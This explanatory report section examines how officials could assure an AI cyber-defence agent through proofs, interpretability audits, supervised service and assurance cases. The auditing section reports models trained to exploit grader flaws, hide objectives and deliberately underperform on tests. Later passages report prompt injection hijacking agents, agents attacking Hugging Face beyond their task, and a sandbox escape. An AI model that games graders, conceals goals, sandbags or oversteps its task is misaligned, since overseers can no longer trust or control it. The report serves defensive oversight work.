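An official assessing conventional software can use evidence about how a product works as well as what it does. Reviewers read source code, and computer scientists have proved a few products correct. A proof covers every input, including attacks nobody has thought of, so it doesn't depend on a sample of test alerts. For the model in the host-isolation agent, the nearest equivalents are neural network verification, which proves statements about a network's outputs, and interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network represent.

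### The proof of seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code does what its specification describes and nothing else. Software called a proof assistant checked every step. On some processors, the developers have since extended the proof to the binary code that the machine runs. They have also proved that, without permission, one program on seL4 cannot change another's data, block its access to resources or read its secrets.

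The developers report that more than 15 years of testing and use have turned up no functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. They did find small defects in every class of unverified code, such as the code that starts the kernel. They also cite a study in which automated testing made every C compiler tested produce wrong code except CompCert, which has a similar proof and was tested for about six processor-years.

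seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take for granted. The hardware must work as their model of it predicts. About 340 lines of low-level code for Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be right. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or behave properly. The secrecy proof also leaves out timing channels, through which a program learns a secret from how long an operation takes. Reviewers can check a list this short by other means, which is much of the proof's value to an official.

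Very few certified products have such a proof. Even the highest Common Criteria level requires only a formally verified design, whereas the seL4 proof also covers the code.

An agent could run on seL4, a formally verified microkernel, and engineers could also prove that the small program limiting the agent's actions is correct. Both proofs would hold whatever the model did, because neither is about the model.

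### Why Rice's theorem is not the obstacle

People who doubt that anyone can prove an AI system safe often cite Rice's theorem, published in 1953. It states that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program behaves in a particular way, such as never deleting a file. The only exceptions are behaviors that all programs share or that none has. *The Verification Gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines Rice's theorem with other theorems to argue that universal verification of general-purpose AI safety is impossible.

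The theorem applies to operating systems as much as to agents, yet the seL4 proof exists. A proof about one program doesn't need a procedure that works for all programs, and seL4's designers wrote the kernel with the proof in mind. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns no answer. An official could use such a checker safely by rejecting any program that it doesn't approve.

A language model is in one respect easier to verify than an ordinary program. It accepts a limited amount of text and does a fixed amount of arithmetic to score the next token, so Rice's theorem does not rule out checking every input in principle. In practice, there are far too many inputs for anyone ever to check them all. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10<sup>4,701</sup> possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

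*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives another general limit, which holds regardless of computing power. It arises because an individual case can contain more information than a fixed formal system can describe. Some safe systems may therefore have no proof of safety in a given formal system, but the result doesn't show that any particular agent is one of them.

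A more immediate obstacle is that nobody has a formal specification of what the agent should do. seL4's developers could write one for the kernel because it manages things inside the computer, such as memory addresses and access rights. To prove that the agent isolates a computer only when an intruder controls it, someone would have to define "an intruder controls it" in terms of the text the agent receives. But an intruder and the IT department's scanner can produce identical logs, so no such definition can always be right. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar objection, that linking an agent's actions to their real-world results is intractable without a complete physical model of the world.

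For most rules that are easy to state formally, a monitor takes far less work than a proof that the model will follow them.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Researchers compare tools for proving properties of neural networks in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. In each task, a tool is given a network, a range of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. Within a time limit, it must prove that the property holds for every input in the range or find an input for which it fails.

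The most successful tools calculate with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a neuron computes a − b and outputs zero if the result is negative. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.7 and 0.9, then a − b lies between −0.5 and −0.1, so the neuron outputs zero for every input in those ranges. The tool calculates such ranges layer by layer, from the network's input to its final output.

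The ranges can become too wide to be useful. For example, a simple calculation treats the two copies of a in a − a as unrelated, so it gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 even though the answer is always zero. Better tools track some of the relationships between values. When the range is still too wide, they split the problem into smaller cases and check each one. The number of cases can grow very quickly, which is the main reason large networks are so difficult to verify.

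| Network in the competition | Parameters | What the tool tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice obeys a given rule over a range of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence and its rewordings gets the same label |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its label when each color value changes by up to 1/255 |
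| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its label when some or all of its pixels change slightly |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. However, the researchers who propose the tasks often adapt them to what the tools can handle. The vision transformers are the networks in the table most similar to a language model, and their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification practical. The sentence classifier works on numbers that a separate language model produced from the text, and no tool had to verify that language model.

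The verifiers also make mistakes. An early version of one tool gave 955 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, another tool gave 94, and the winning tool gave one. The organizers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, as seL4's developers already do.

Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem. Their largest network has 138 million parameters. Qwen3-235B, the open model in the Feynman experiment, has about 1,700 times as many. Makers of the leading closed models generally do not publish how large those models are.

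Researchers have begun to apply related methods to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2 would choose the same next token when the numbers representing a prompt changed slightly. At one size of change, the method confirmed that the token would stay the same for 54 percent of 50 samples. The figure fell to 40 percent after the researchers increased a safety factor to eliminate false confirmations. They chose that factor by experiment, so the result is weaker than a proof like seL4's. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

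Such a proof could partly restore the classes of input that certification depends on. If someone proved that the agent treats an alert the same way whatever the unfamiliar program is called, the laboratory would need to test only one name. But changing "netprobe" to "it-netprobe" replaces some tokens with others, which is usually a much larger change than the ones in these experiments. The proof would also show only that the agent's decision would not change with the name, so the agent could still be wrong about the fuel computer under every name.

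### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to supply the missing specification. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of sufficiently capable or risky systems should have to provide such guarantees, just as builders of critical infrastructure must meet high safety standards.

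For the host-isolation agent, the world model would have to describe which services depend on which computers, how an intruder might move between them and what happens when a computer goes offline. The specification might require that no delivery be more than an hour late because of the agent. The verifier would check the agent, or each plan it makes, against both.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out the specific threats. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known of such practical limits for decades, and that people should be extremely skeptical of claims that proofs will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats.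 A defense of the proposal, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, treats these two criticisms as the most substantive. Some supporters of proof-based safety reply that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, so someone will have to design them around formal models anyway.

The critics seem right about military networks in the near term. The seL4 proof also depends on a model of the world, but that model covers little more than a processor and its memory, which the manufacturer designed to be predictable. A world model for the agent would have to include an intruder trying to do something the defenders don't expect. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research aim and says they are still hard to build.

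It also lists the more modest approach of extracting part of what a model has learned and rewriting it as formally verified code. It gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognizes her mother's face the way she does. Engineers could probably extract the agent's routine responses to port scans this way. The result would be a fixed-function tool, which the existing process can certify. But the agent's judgement about unfamiliar programs might be impossible to extract.

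### Searching a model for hidden objectives

Interpretability researchers look inside the model for particular problems, so they do not need a complete specification. One way to measure their success is an auditing game, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue high scores from the software that graded it, even by exploiting flaws in the grading, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

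This showed that an audit can work, but one model and four teams are too few to show how often. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They planted 14 behaviors, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests or agreement with users who are wrong. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the model not to confess it. An AI investigator, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

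With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent. That tool examines only the model's output, not its internals. A second model writes many passages, and the model under investigation continues them outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal what it hides in conversation.

The tools that examined the models' internals were less successful. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on the models with the stronger training against confession. Sometimes a tool found relevant evidence that the investigator could not interpret. For example, one tool detected features related to programming contests inside a model that faked solutions to coding problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles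 and code.

Other experiments suggest that many audits succeed because the model's own answers reveal the problem. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases and found a strong correlation (0.79) between how readily a model stated its bias and how well an auditor without internal access performed. *Pando* (2026) found that when a model's explanations were honest, asking it questions worked at least as well as any internal method. When the explanations were missing or misleading, some internal methods helped, particularly those that trace which parts of the input influenced an answer. Internal methods may therefore be most useful for the models that are hardest to trust, although most of the internal methods tested in *Pando* failed.

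Natural faults may also be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether success with planted behaviors carries over to natural ones. More capable investigators might do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

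Even a perfect search for hidden objectives might miss what an official most needs to know about the host-isolation agent. An agent with no hidden objective could still isolate the fuel computer because it misread a log.

An agent's written reasoning is the easiest internal evidence to read, and it can help staff reconstruct why the agent isolated a particular computer. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses the need for other auditing methods as well.

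### What an official could use now

An authorization package could already include an audit of the model by people who did not build it. If the auditors found that the model ignored alerts containing a certain phrase, a single repeatable example would give the official good enough reason to refuse authorization.

A clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behavior. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model has a hidden behavior like those in *AuditBench*. If an auditor would find such a behavior 58 percent of the time and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the chance to about 4.5 percent. On the hardest group of models, the investigator's average success rate was 22.2 percent, and a clean result at that rate would lower the chance only to about 8 percent. The false alarm rate is unknown, because every model in *AuditBench* had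 a hidden behavior.

The official could ask for a test of the auditors. The laboratory would give them several copies of the agent, some with planted faults and some without, and count how many they classified correctly. This would be expensive, but an official who has to rely on an audit should know roughly how often the auditors are wrong.

The package should include proofs about the conventional software around the model, and perhaps about a small neural network with one narrow job. The VNN-COMP tasks include malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, and a proof that small changes to a file cannot alter such a classifier's answer would help a defender. But the official cannot yet use proofs or audits to determine how often the agent will isolate the wrong computer.

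A military buyer of a closed model may not get even this much. Neural network verifiers need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and interpretability tools need access to its internal calculations. A vendor that offers its model only as a service might provide neither, and might also block the raw text input that the best tool in *AuditBench* requires. In another exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors without internal access could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

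The buyer could negotiate access for a government laboratory before signing the contract, when the vendor has the most reason to agree. Otherwise, the official would have to rely on the vendor's own audit or choose an open model, which may be less capable.

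## Can an agent be qualified by supervised service, as a human operator is?

Military networks already depend on human operators, whom nobody can test exhaustively or prove correct. Two analysts may respond differently to the same port scan, and the same analyst may respond differently at the end of a night shift. The military still lets them cut computers off from the network because it trusts the vetting, training and supervised work that come first. Army Cyber Command has begun to put AI agents through a similar process.

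### How a person earns the authority

Human operators are vetted before they start work. One Army cyber post advertised on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, requires a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material. Investigators check an applicant's past for signs of disloyalty or debts that someone could exploit.

The Defense Department's 8140 series of policies sets qualification rules for each cyber work role. Under another USAJOBS advertisement, a new employee has nine months to meet the foundational requirements, which cover knowledge and are usually met with a course, degree or certificate. Within twelve months, the employee must meet the resident requirements by showing on the job that they can do the work. They must also complete 20 hours of continuing professional development. Some Army posts add a job qualification record, in which a supervisor signs off tasks as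 the employee masters them.

The department is also changing how it selects people. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it now defines 79 cybersecurity positions and wants to give candidates for them timed tests on a cyber range. Mark Gorak, one of the officials responsible, said he did not care about a candidate's education or 30 years of experience, only about whether they could do the job today.

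Even a qualified analyst usually starts with limited permissions and a senior colleague to ask. An analyst who abuses those permissions can lose their clearance or job and, in serious cases, go to prison.

None of this measures how often the analyst will isolate the wrong computer. If a candidate handles twelve alerts on a range without a mistake, the formula for clean test runs rules out only error rates above 22 percent. The examiner's confidence comes mainly from knowing what people are like. Someone who can explain why an administrator's login at 02:04 is suspicious can probably also explain one at 03:10, and will probably ask for help with a case they don't understand. A language model could handle the same twelve alerts correctly and then fail on one that any successful human candidate would find easy. Meeting the human standard is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a person.

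### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build and train agents. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026), the task force had eight to ten members and needed about 45 days to create agents that imitated human workflows. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements". It had avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost.

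AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that each have a human work role, such as host analyst or data engineer. Each agent has a job qualification record and trains to the same standards as people in that role. It then goes on missions while a person watches. If it makes a mistake, it learns the right way to do the task and retrains.

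Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads US Army Cyber Command, told a conference in October that the command treats each agent "just like a human operator". New agents are allowed to do little, and the command loosens their limits as they learn. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. Eubank said that all work still had a human in the loop, and MeriTalk (2026) quotes him saying that every machine team checks in with its human team daily. It is unclear whether a person approves each action beforehand. If the daily check were the only one, an agent could isolate a computer at two in the morning and nobody might review the decision until the afternoon.

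Eubank also said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", DefenseScoop reported. This is encouraging, but he had described what happens when agents make mistakes, so "strayed" presumably means leaving the assigned task rather than doing it wrong. The command does not appear to have published how many actions its agents have taken, how many were wrong, or how often it has retrained them, so nobody outside the command can calculate a failure rate.

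### Project Griffin

The Army is also buying agents through Project Griffin, which grew out of an exercise in which 15 technology companies helped the Pentagon plan for thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks. The Army asked for a defensive system that would start with seven kinds of response, from temporary firewall blocks to vulnerability patches, according to DefenseScoop.

The solicitation called for several safeguards that a supervisor would want. The system must record everything it does, and administrators must be able to adjust the confidence thresholds that determine how strongly it responds. They must also have a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds and an "undo" function. The undo function could reconnect the fuel computer, but it could not restore a delivery the base had already missed.

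The Vanguard USA, citing *National Defense* magazine, reports that the solicitation was open for a week and drew 108 submissions. The Army cut these to ten companies and then to two. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that on October 26 the Army named Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said these first awards cover automatic responses within limits that a human operator sets. He has also raised the possibility of fully autonomous responses later, but acknowledged that they would involve legal and policy questions. They would also involve the decisions that Hermann, at DISA, said the department did not yet know how to accredit.

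No results from the pilot appear to be public. Pugh did say that Panoptic Junction, the Army's existing AI monitoring platform, detects malicious activity about 90 percent of the time. That figure does not measure false alarms, which matter much more once software acts on what it detects. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 events are malicious, and the platform detects nine of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would raise about 109 alarms, and an agent that acted on all of them would be wrong about 100 times.

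### Ninety days without a failure

A supervised agent can build a record much faster than a person. Suppose analysts check 200 of the host-isolation agent's actions every day for 90 days and find no failures. After 18,000 clean actions, the official can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 6,000.

This is better evidence than the same number of laboratory runs because the tasks are real. But at 200 actions a day, a failure rate of one in 6,000 means one failure every 30 days. A busier agent would get a lower rate per action but the same rate per month, because 90 clean days can only rule out failures more frequent than about one every 30 days. If a commander can accept one wrong isolation a year, the agent needs a clean record of about three years.

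The calculation also treats every action alike, and most of the 18,000 are probably log queries. If 180 of them were isolations, the record shows only that the agent gets fewer than one isolation in 60 wrong. If ten of those isolations involved critical computers, the upper limit on the error rate for those ten is 26 percent. The official would want a separate count for each type of action.

The actions are not really independent either, because an agent that misunderstands an alert at the start may take 20 wrong steps in a row. If the 200 daily actions belong to ten investigations, it is safer to count the 900 investigations rather than individual actions, which puts the limit at about one in 300.

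The model, tools and conditions must also stay the same throughout. Army Cyber Command's method is sensible, but it keeps changing them. Each retraining produces a new version of the agent, so an agent retrained weekly never builds up more than 1,400 actions in one version. At that point the upper limit on its error rate is one in 470. Loosening the agent's restrictions has a similar effect. Three months of reading logs without a mistake is poor evidence that the agent will isolate computers correctly, because it has not yet isolated any.

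The agent may also have met no serious intruder during the ninety days, in which case there would be no record of how it performs against one. A planned Army project for automated purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders cooperate to test a network, could help by adding realistic attacks to the agent's ordinary work.

People get authority on much less evidence than this, so requiring more from an agent might seem unfair. The fairest comparison would count how often human analysts make the same mistake. Suppose an analyst isolates five computers a day and is wrong once in 200 times. An agent that isolates 200 a day and is wrong once in 6,000 times has one-thirtieth of the analyst's error rate, but it makes a mistake every 30 days and the analyst every 40. Each isolation is safer with the agent, but the network is slightly worse off overall if the extra isolations weren't needed.

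### Copies of one operator

Ten analysts at a base may share blind spots from the same training course, but one will often notice what another has missed. Ten copies of an agent share one model, so they may all misread the same log. The copies are more alike than the separately written programs that failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

If an attacker tries the same trick on 17 analysts, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of falling for it, the chance that nine or more do is about two in 100 trillion. If one model with the same 1 percent chance runs all 17 agents and responds to the trick the same way every time, the chance that they all fall for it is 1 percent. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a commander who can replace one deceived analyst cannot replace the whole watch. It is not public whether the Army's 17 agentic elements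 share a model.

An update can also make much of an agent's service record inapplicable. A human analyst returns from a training course nearly the same person, with some new knowledge, but a new model may handle familiar alerts differently. The Army is speeding up its reviews of software changes with Project Gatekeeper, a platform launched in October that scans a vendor's code and drafts the compliance paperwork. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* reports the Army's claim that this cuts a review from months to minutes. Such a scan would not show whether the old model's record still applies to the new one.

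Vetting has no good equivalent for agents. A background check can establish that an analyst is unlikely to work for an enemy, who then has to find and recruit someone. Prompt injection can make a previously reliable agent act for the enemy mid-shift, through a line of text in a log. People fall for planted messages too, as in phishing, but an analyst who received an odd order to disconnect the fuel computer could telephone the supposed sender. DefenseScoop reports that Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, told companies that vulnerable agents on the network would make it worse: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

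Punishment does not deter an agent either. This matters more for deliberate rule-breaking than for honest mistakes, since an analyst who misreads a log is not weighing the risk of a court-martial. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognized that the attack was outside their task. A human analyst who recognized the same thing would have had a career and a clearance to lose. Retraining can correct an agent, but only after someone notices what it did.

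Accountability therefore stays with people. Eubank says humans are responsible for all the risk, and that the command has not let any agent assume risk on its own behalf. This rule is right, but it is fair to the responsible officer only if that officer can really supervise the work.

### Can the checkers keep up?

An analyst who spends an eight-hour shift checking 200 actions has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the agent's workload grows to 2,000 actions, that falls to about 14 seconds. According to Eubank, an agent did in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Even if checking the work takes only a tenth as long as doing it by hand, the officer would need more than two working weeks to check two days' output.

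Some mistakes also don't show up until after the check. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads DISA, thinks the department must conduct cyber defense "agentically" to keep pace with its adversaries. But he warned of the second- and third-order effects of automated configuration changes (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). An analyst might approve a reasonable firewall change on Monday and learn on Thursday that it had stopped a backup.

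Checkers also miss a larger share of errors as the agent improves, because errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching cluttered pictures for particular objects missed 7 percent of them when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Checking an agent's decisions is a different task, and the agent's errors may be far rarer than one in 100. If analysts missed 30 percent of failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate after 18,000 apparently clean actions would rise from 1.7 to 2.4 in 10,000. If they missed 90 percent, it would be 17 in 10,000, or one failure every three days.

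Supervisors may also defer to the agent, a tendency known as automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task set in a security context, some with advice from an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, not trained analysts, so the result may not apply directly to analysts. It still gives reason for caution about the Pentagon's plan to add AI training to every cybersecurity role, because a short course might lead wary analysts to trust AI too much.

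To measure how well a unit's analysts catch errors, supervisors could slip 100 deliberately wrong decisions into the queue over several months and count how many the analysts catch. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If the analysts caught 80, the official could correct the agent's record for a miss rate of about 20 percent, though only for errors like the planted ones. The planted errors would also give the analysts something to find.

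Checking fewer actions more carefully would probably help. Analysts could review every isolation and a random tenth of the log queries. The random sample still gives a valid, though weaker, limit for the queries, and the analysts could spend most of their time on the decisions that can stop a fuel delivery.

### Replaying a bad night

Supervisors can rerun an agent's decision but not a person's, because the person would remember the first attempt. If an analyst isolates the wrong computer, the supervisor can ask why, but the explanation may be incomplete or self-serving. If an agent does it, and the unit has saved the model and all its inputs, staff can run the same decision 1,000 times and count how often the agent makes the mistake, which might be three times or 900. They can then rename the suspicious program or reverse two log entries and see whether the decision changes.

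Replay depends on complete records, so the audit trail may be the most useful requirement in the Griffin solicitation. The records must also be stored where the agent cannot alter them. A replay becomes less reliable once the agent departs from its original path. If it queries a server that it ignored in the original run, staff have to guess what the server would have returned.

Replays can also keep part of a service record useful when the model changes. The unit could give the new model the situations behind the 18,000 checked actions and compare its choices with the old model's. If they differed in 2 percent of cases, analysts would have 360 decisions to examine, which would take 90 hours at 15 minutes each. The new model could then run beside the old one for a few weeks, receiving the same live alerts but unable to act on them. A unit could not have a newly hired analyst work through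 their predecessor's last three months of cases before their first shift.

Supervised service is therefore more suitable for collecting evidence about an agent than for licensing it like a human operator. An analyst's qualification remains valid when the analyst moves to another base or starts using new tools. An agent's record would have to list the model version, instructions, tools and network that produced it, and an official at another base would need to know which of these had changed.

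## Can an assurance case turn partial evidence into a decision?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in safety-critical industries usually call it a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

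An official deciding about the host-isolation agent might have a tested limit on isolations, a few months of supervised service and some red-team results. An assurance case is a way to work out whether these are enough together, though none is enough alone.

### The parts of a case

An assurance case starts with a top claim and supports it with smaller claims, each resting on evidence such as test results. The argument explains why the top claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a stricter version in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want every step of the argument to be deductive, so that nobody can accept the smaller claims and still reasonably reject the top one. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) adds that their cases also include side claims, which state the assumptions behind a step in the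 argument, and defeaters, which record doubts that could overturn a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence.

Engineers often draw an assurance case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold the strategy for dividing a claim into smaller ones, and circles hold evidence. A small diamond marks a claim that still needs work. A reader can quickly spot claims with no evidence beneath them, but has to read the evidence to find out whether it supports the other claims.

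A control checklist has no top claim. An assessor might confirm that the agent's account has few permissions, that its log works and that the analysts are trained. The agent could pass all of these checks and still isolate the wrong computer one time in ten, because no item covers how much harm the mission can tolerate. But checklists are quicker to complete than assurance cases, two assessors will usually agree on the result, and a persuasive writer cannot argue away a missing control. An assurance case can include a completed checklist as evidence.

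### A case for one segment and ninety days

Suppose an air base wants the agent to isolate computers without an analyst's approval on one part of its network, a segment with 200 workstations. The base has removed the agent's script and firewall tools. A separate, tested program limits the agent to five isolations an hour, ends each one after 20 minutes, and protects a list of critical computers. The agent has worked on this segment under supervision for 90 days, and analysts checked all 180 of its isolations and found no mistakes.

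The top claim is that the expected harm to the mission from running this version of the agent on this segment for 90 days is acceptable. The commander has to define "acceptable", and in this example sets the limit at 1,000 host-minutes of wrongful isolation, or five minutes per workstation. Four claims support the top claim:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded damage: the agent can disrupt at most 100 host-minutes per hour | Laboratory tests of the program that enforces the limits | A workstation that nobody put on the critical list may do essential work |
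| Measured error rate: fewer than one isolation in 60 is wrong | The 180 supervised isolations | Analysts may have missed mistakes, and the next 90 days may bring different alerts |
| Resistance to hostile input: an intruder takes control of the agent at most once in 90 days | Attacks that a red team wrote for this agent, and the base's record of past intrusions | An intruder may find a trick that the red team did not |
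| Detection and reversal: staff notice a hijacked agent and switch it off within two hours | Timed drills, by day and night, in which a red team controls the agent | An intruder may use the agent sparingly to avoid notice |

The argument that connects these claims to the top claim is a sum. If the agent makes n isolations and a fraction p of them are wrong, and if intruders hijack it h times and control it for t hours each time, the expected harm in host-minutes is at most:

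H = 20np + 100ht

With 180 isolations and an error rate of one in 60, the agent makes three mistakes, which account for 60 host-minutes. One two-hour hijacking accounts for up to 200 more. The maximum total of 260 is well below the commander's limit.

The sum also shows which evidence matters most. Even four hijackings of two hours each would bring the total to only 860 host-minutes, so the official can accept fairly rough evidence about resistance to attack. Evidence about detection matters more, because a single evening hijacking that went unnoticed for 12 hours could account for 1,200 host-minutes. The base would therefore probably gain more from another night drill than from another thousand test attacks. Mistakes that the analysts missed matter much less, since the allowance for ordinary mistakes rises only from 60 host-minutes to 75 if the analysts catch just 80 percent of the agent's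 errors.

The weakest part of this case is the side claim that the agent can harm the mission only through wrongful isolations. A reviewer could object that a hijacked agent might write a reassuring summary of a real intrusion, and an analyst who believed it would close the alert. The intruder could then carry on, even though H would be zero. The base could resolve this defeater by keeping the original alerts in the analysts' queue and giving the agent no way to close them. Another reviewer might point out that an intruder could have the agent isolate the workstation of the only analyst investigating, so analysts' workstations belong on the critical list.

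Some doubts will remain. For example, analysts may watch the segment less closely once the agent is working there, and nobody can rule this out beforehand. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), an Assurance 2.0 case is complete only when someone has accepted its unresolved doubts. The official who signs this case would therefore be accepting a specific, written risk.

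### Adding a shell or changing the model

If the base gives the agent a shell, the bounded damage claim fails first, because a script can get around the program. The claim is about what the agent can do, so it fails even if the agent never uses the shell. The sum then has no upper limit for the damage from a hijacking. Switching the agent off within two hours is also less reassuring, since the 20-minute timer can end an isolation but cannot restore files a script has deleted.

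A model update does not affect the bounded damage claim. It first invalidates the measured error rate, because the old model made the 180 isolations and the official does not know p for the new one. The red team also needs to repeat its tests, although most of the evidence from the drills should still hold. Until the base has new evidence, only the limit on damage supports the top claim, and an agent that isolated the wrong computers as fast as the program allowed would use up the commander's 1,000 host-minutes in ten hours.

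The official could tighten the limits. A limit of one ten-minute isolation a day would allow at most 900 host-minutes in 90 days, so the case would need no evidence about the model. But such an agent would hardly slow an intruder. The base would do better to have analysts approve the new model's isolations until the model has its own record.

### A framework from inside the Defense Department

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes cases of this kind for US military AI. The paper comes from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office, the nonprofit MITRE Corporation and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Every case would have the same top claim, that within its defined scope the system "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks ..."

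Their process has three phases. Developers first describe the system and its mission, write the claims, and decide what evidence each claim needs and who will review it. They then test and improve the system until the reviewers accept the case. After that, they monitor the system in service and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies a risk the case does not cover.

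Kapusta and colleagues want this because the department usually reviews safety, cybersecurity, performance and ethics separately. They describe penetration testers who look for familiar software flaws in a robot but never try feeding its AI deceptive images. A safety board confirms that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable without considering that such images could make it move dangerously, so the robot passes both reviews with the problem still there. The host-isolation agent could pass review with a similar gap, since the authorizing official is not responsible for the model's performance. A single top claim about both outcomes and risks would at least put them in one document.

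The framework would supplement the authority to operate (ATO) process, and developers could reuse evidence from the existing package. But the framework does not set acceptable levels of risk or performance or assign responsibilities, so the base would still have to choose its 1,000 host-minutes figure and decide who signs. Kapusta and colleagues report no trial, and they acknowledge that programs need more detail to apply the process.

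### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

AI developers have also taken up the idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presented safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. On September 28, 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and a later escape from one of its sandboxes, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

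OpenAI's guidelines call for live monitoring, tamper-proof records of what agents did, and thresholds that block a run if the model recognizes tests too often. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to this kind of training, not to a finished model's use inside or outside the company. A military buyer therefore could not simply put OpenAI's document in its own package, although the results on test awareness would be useful evidence about a model.

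According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. These rules give people who want the run to go ahead a reason to look for problems, but every reviewer would still work for a company that needs new models to sell.

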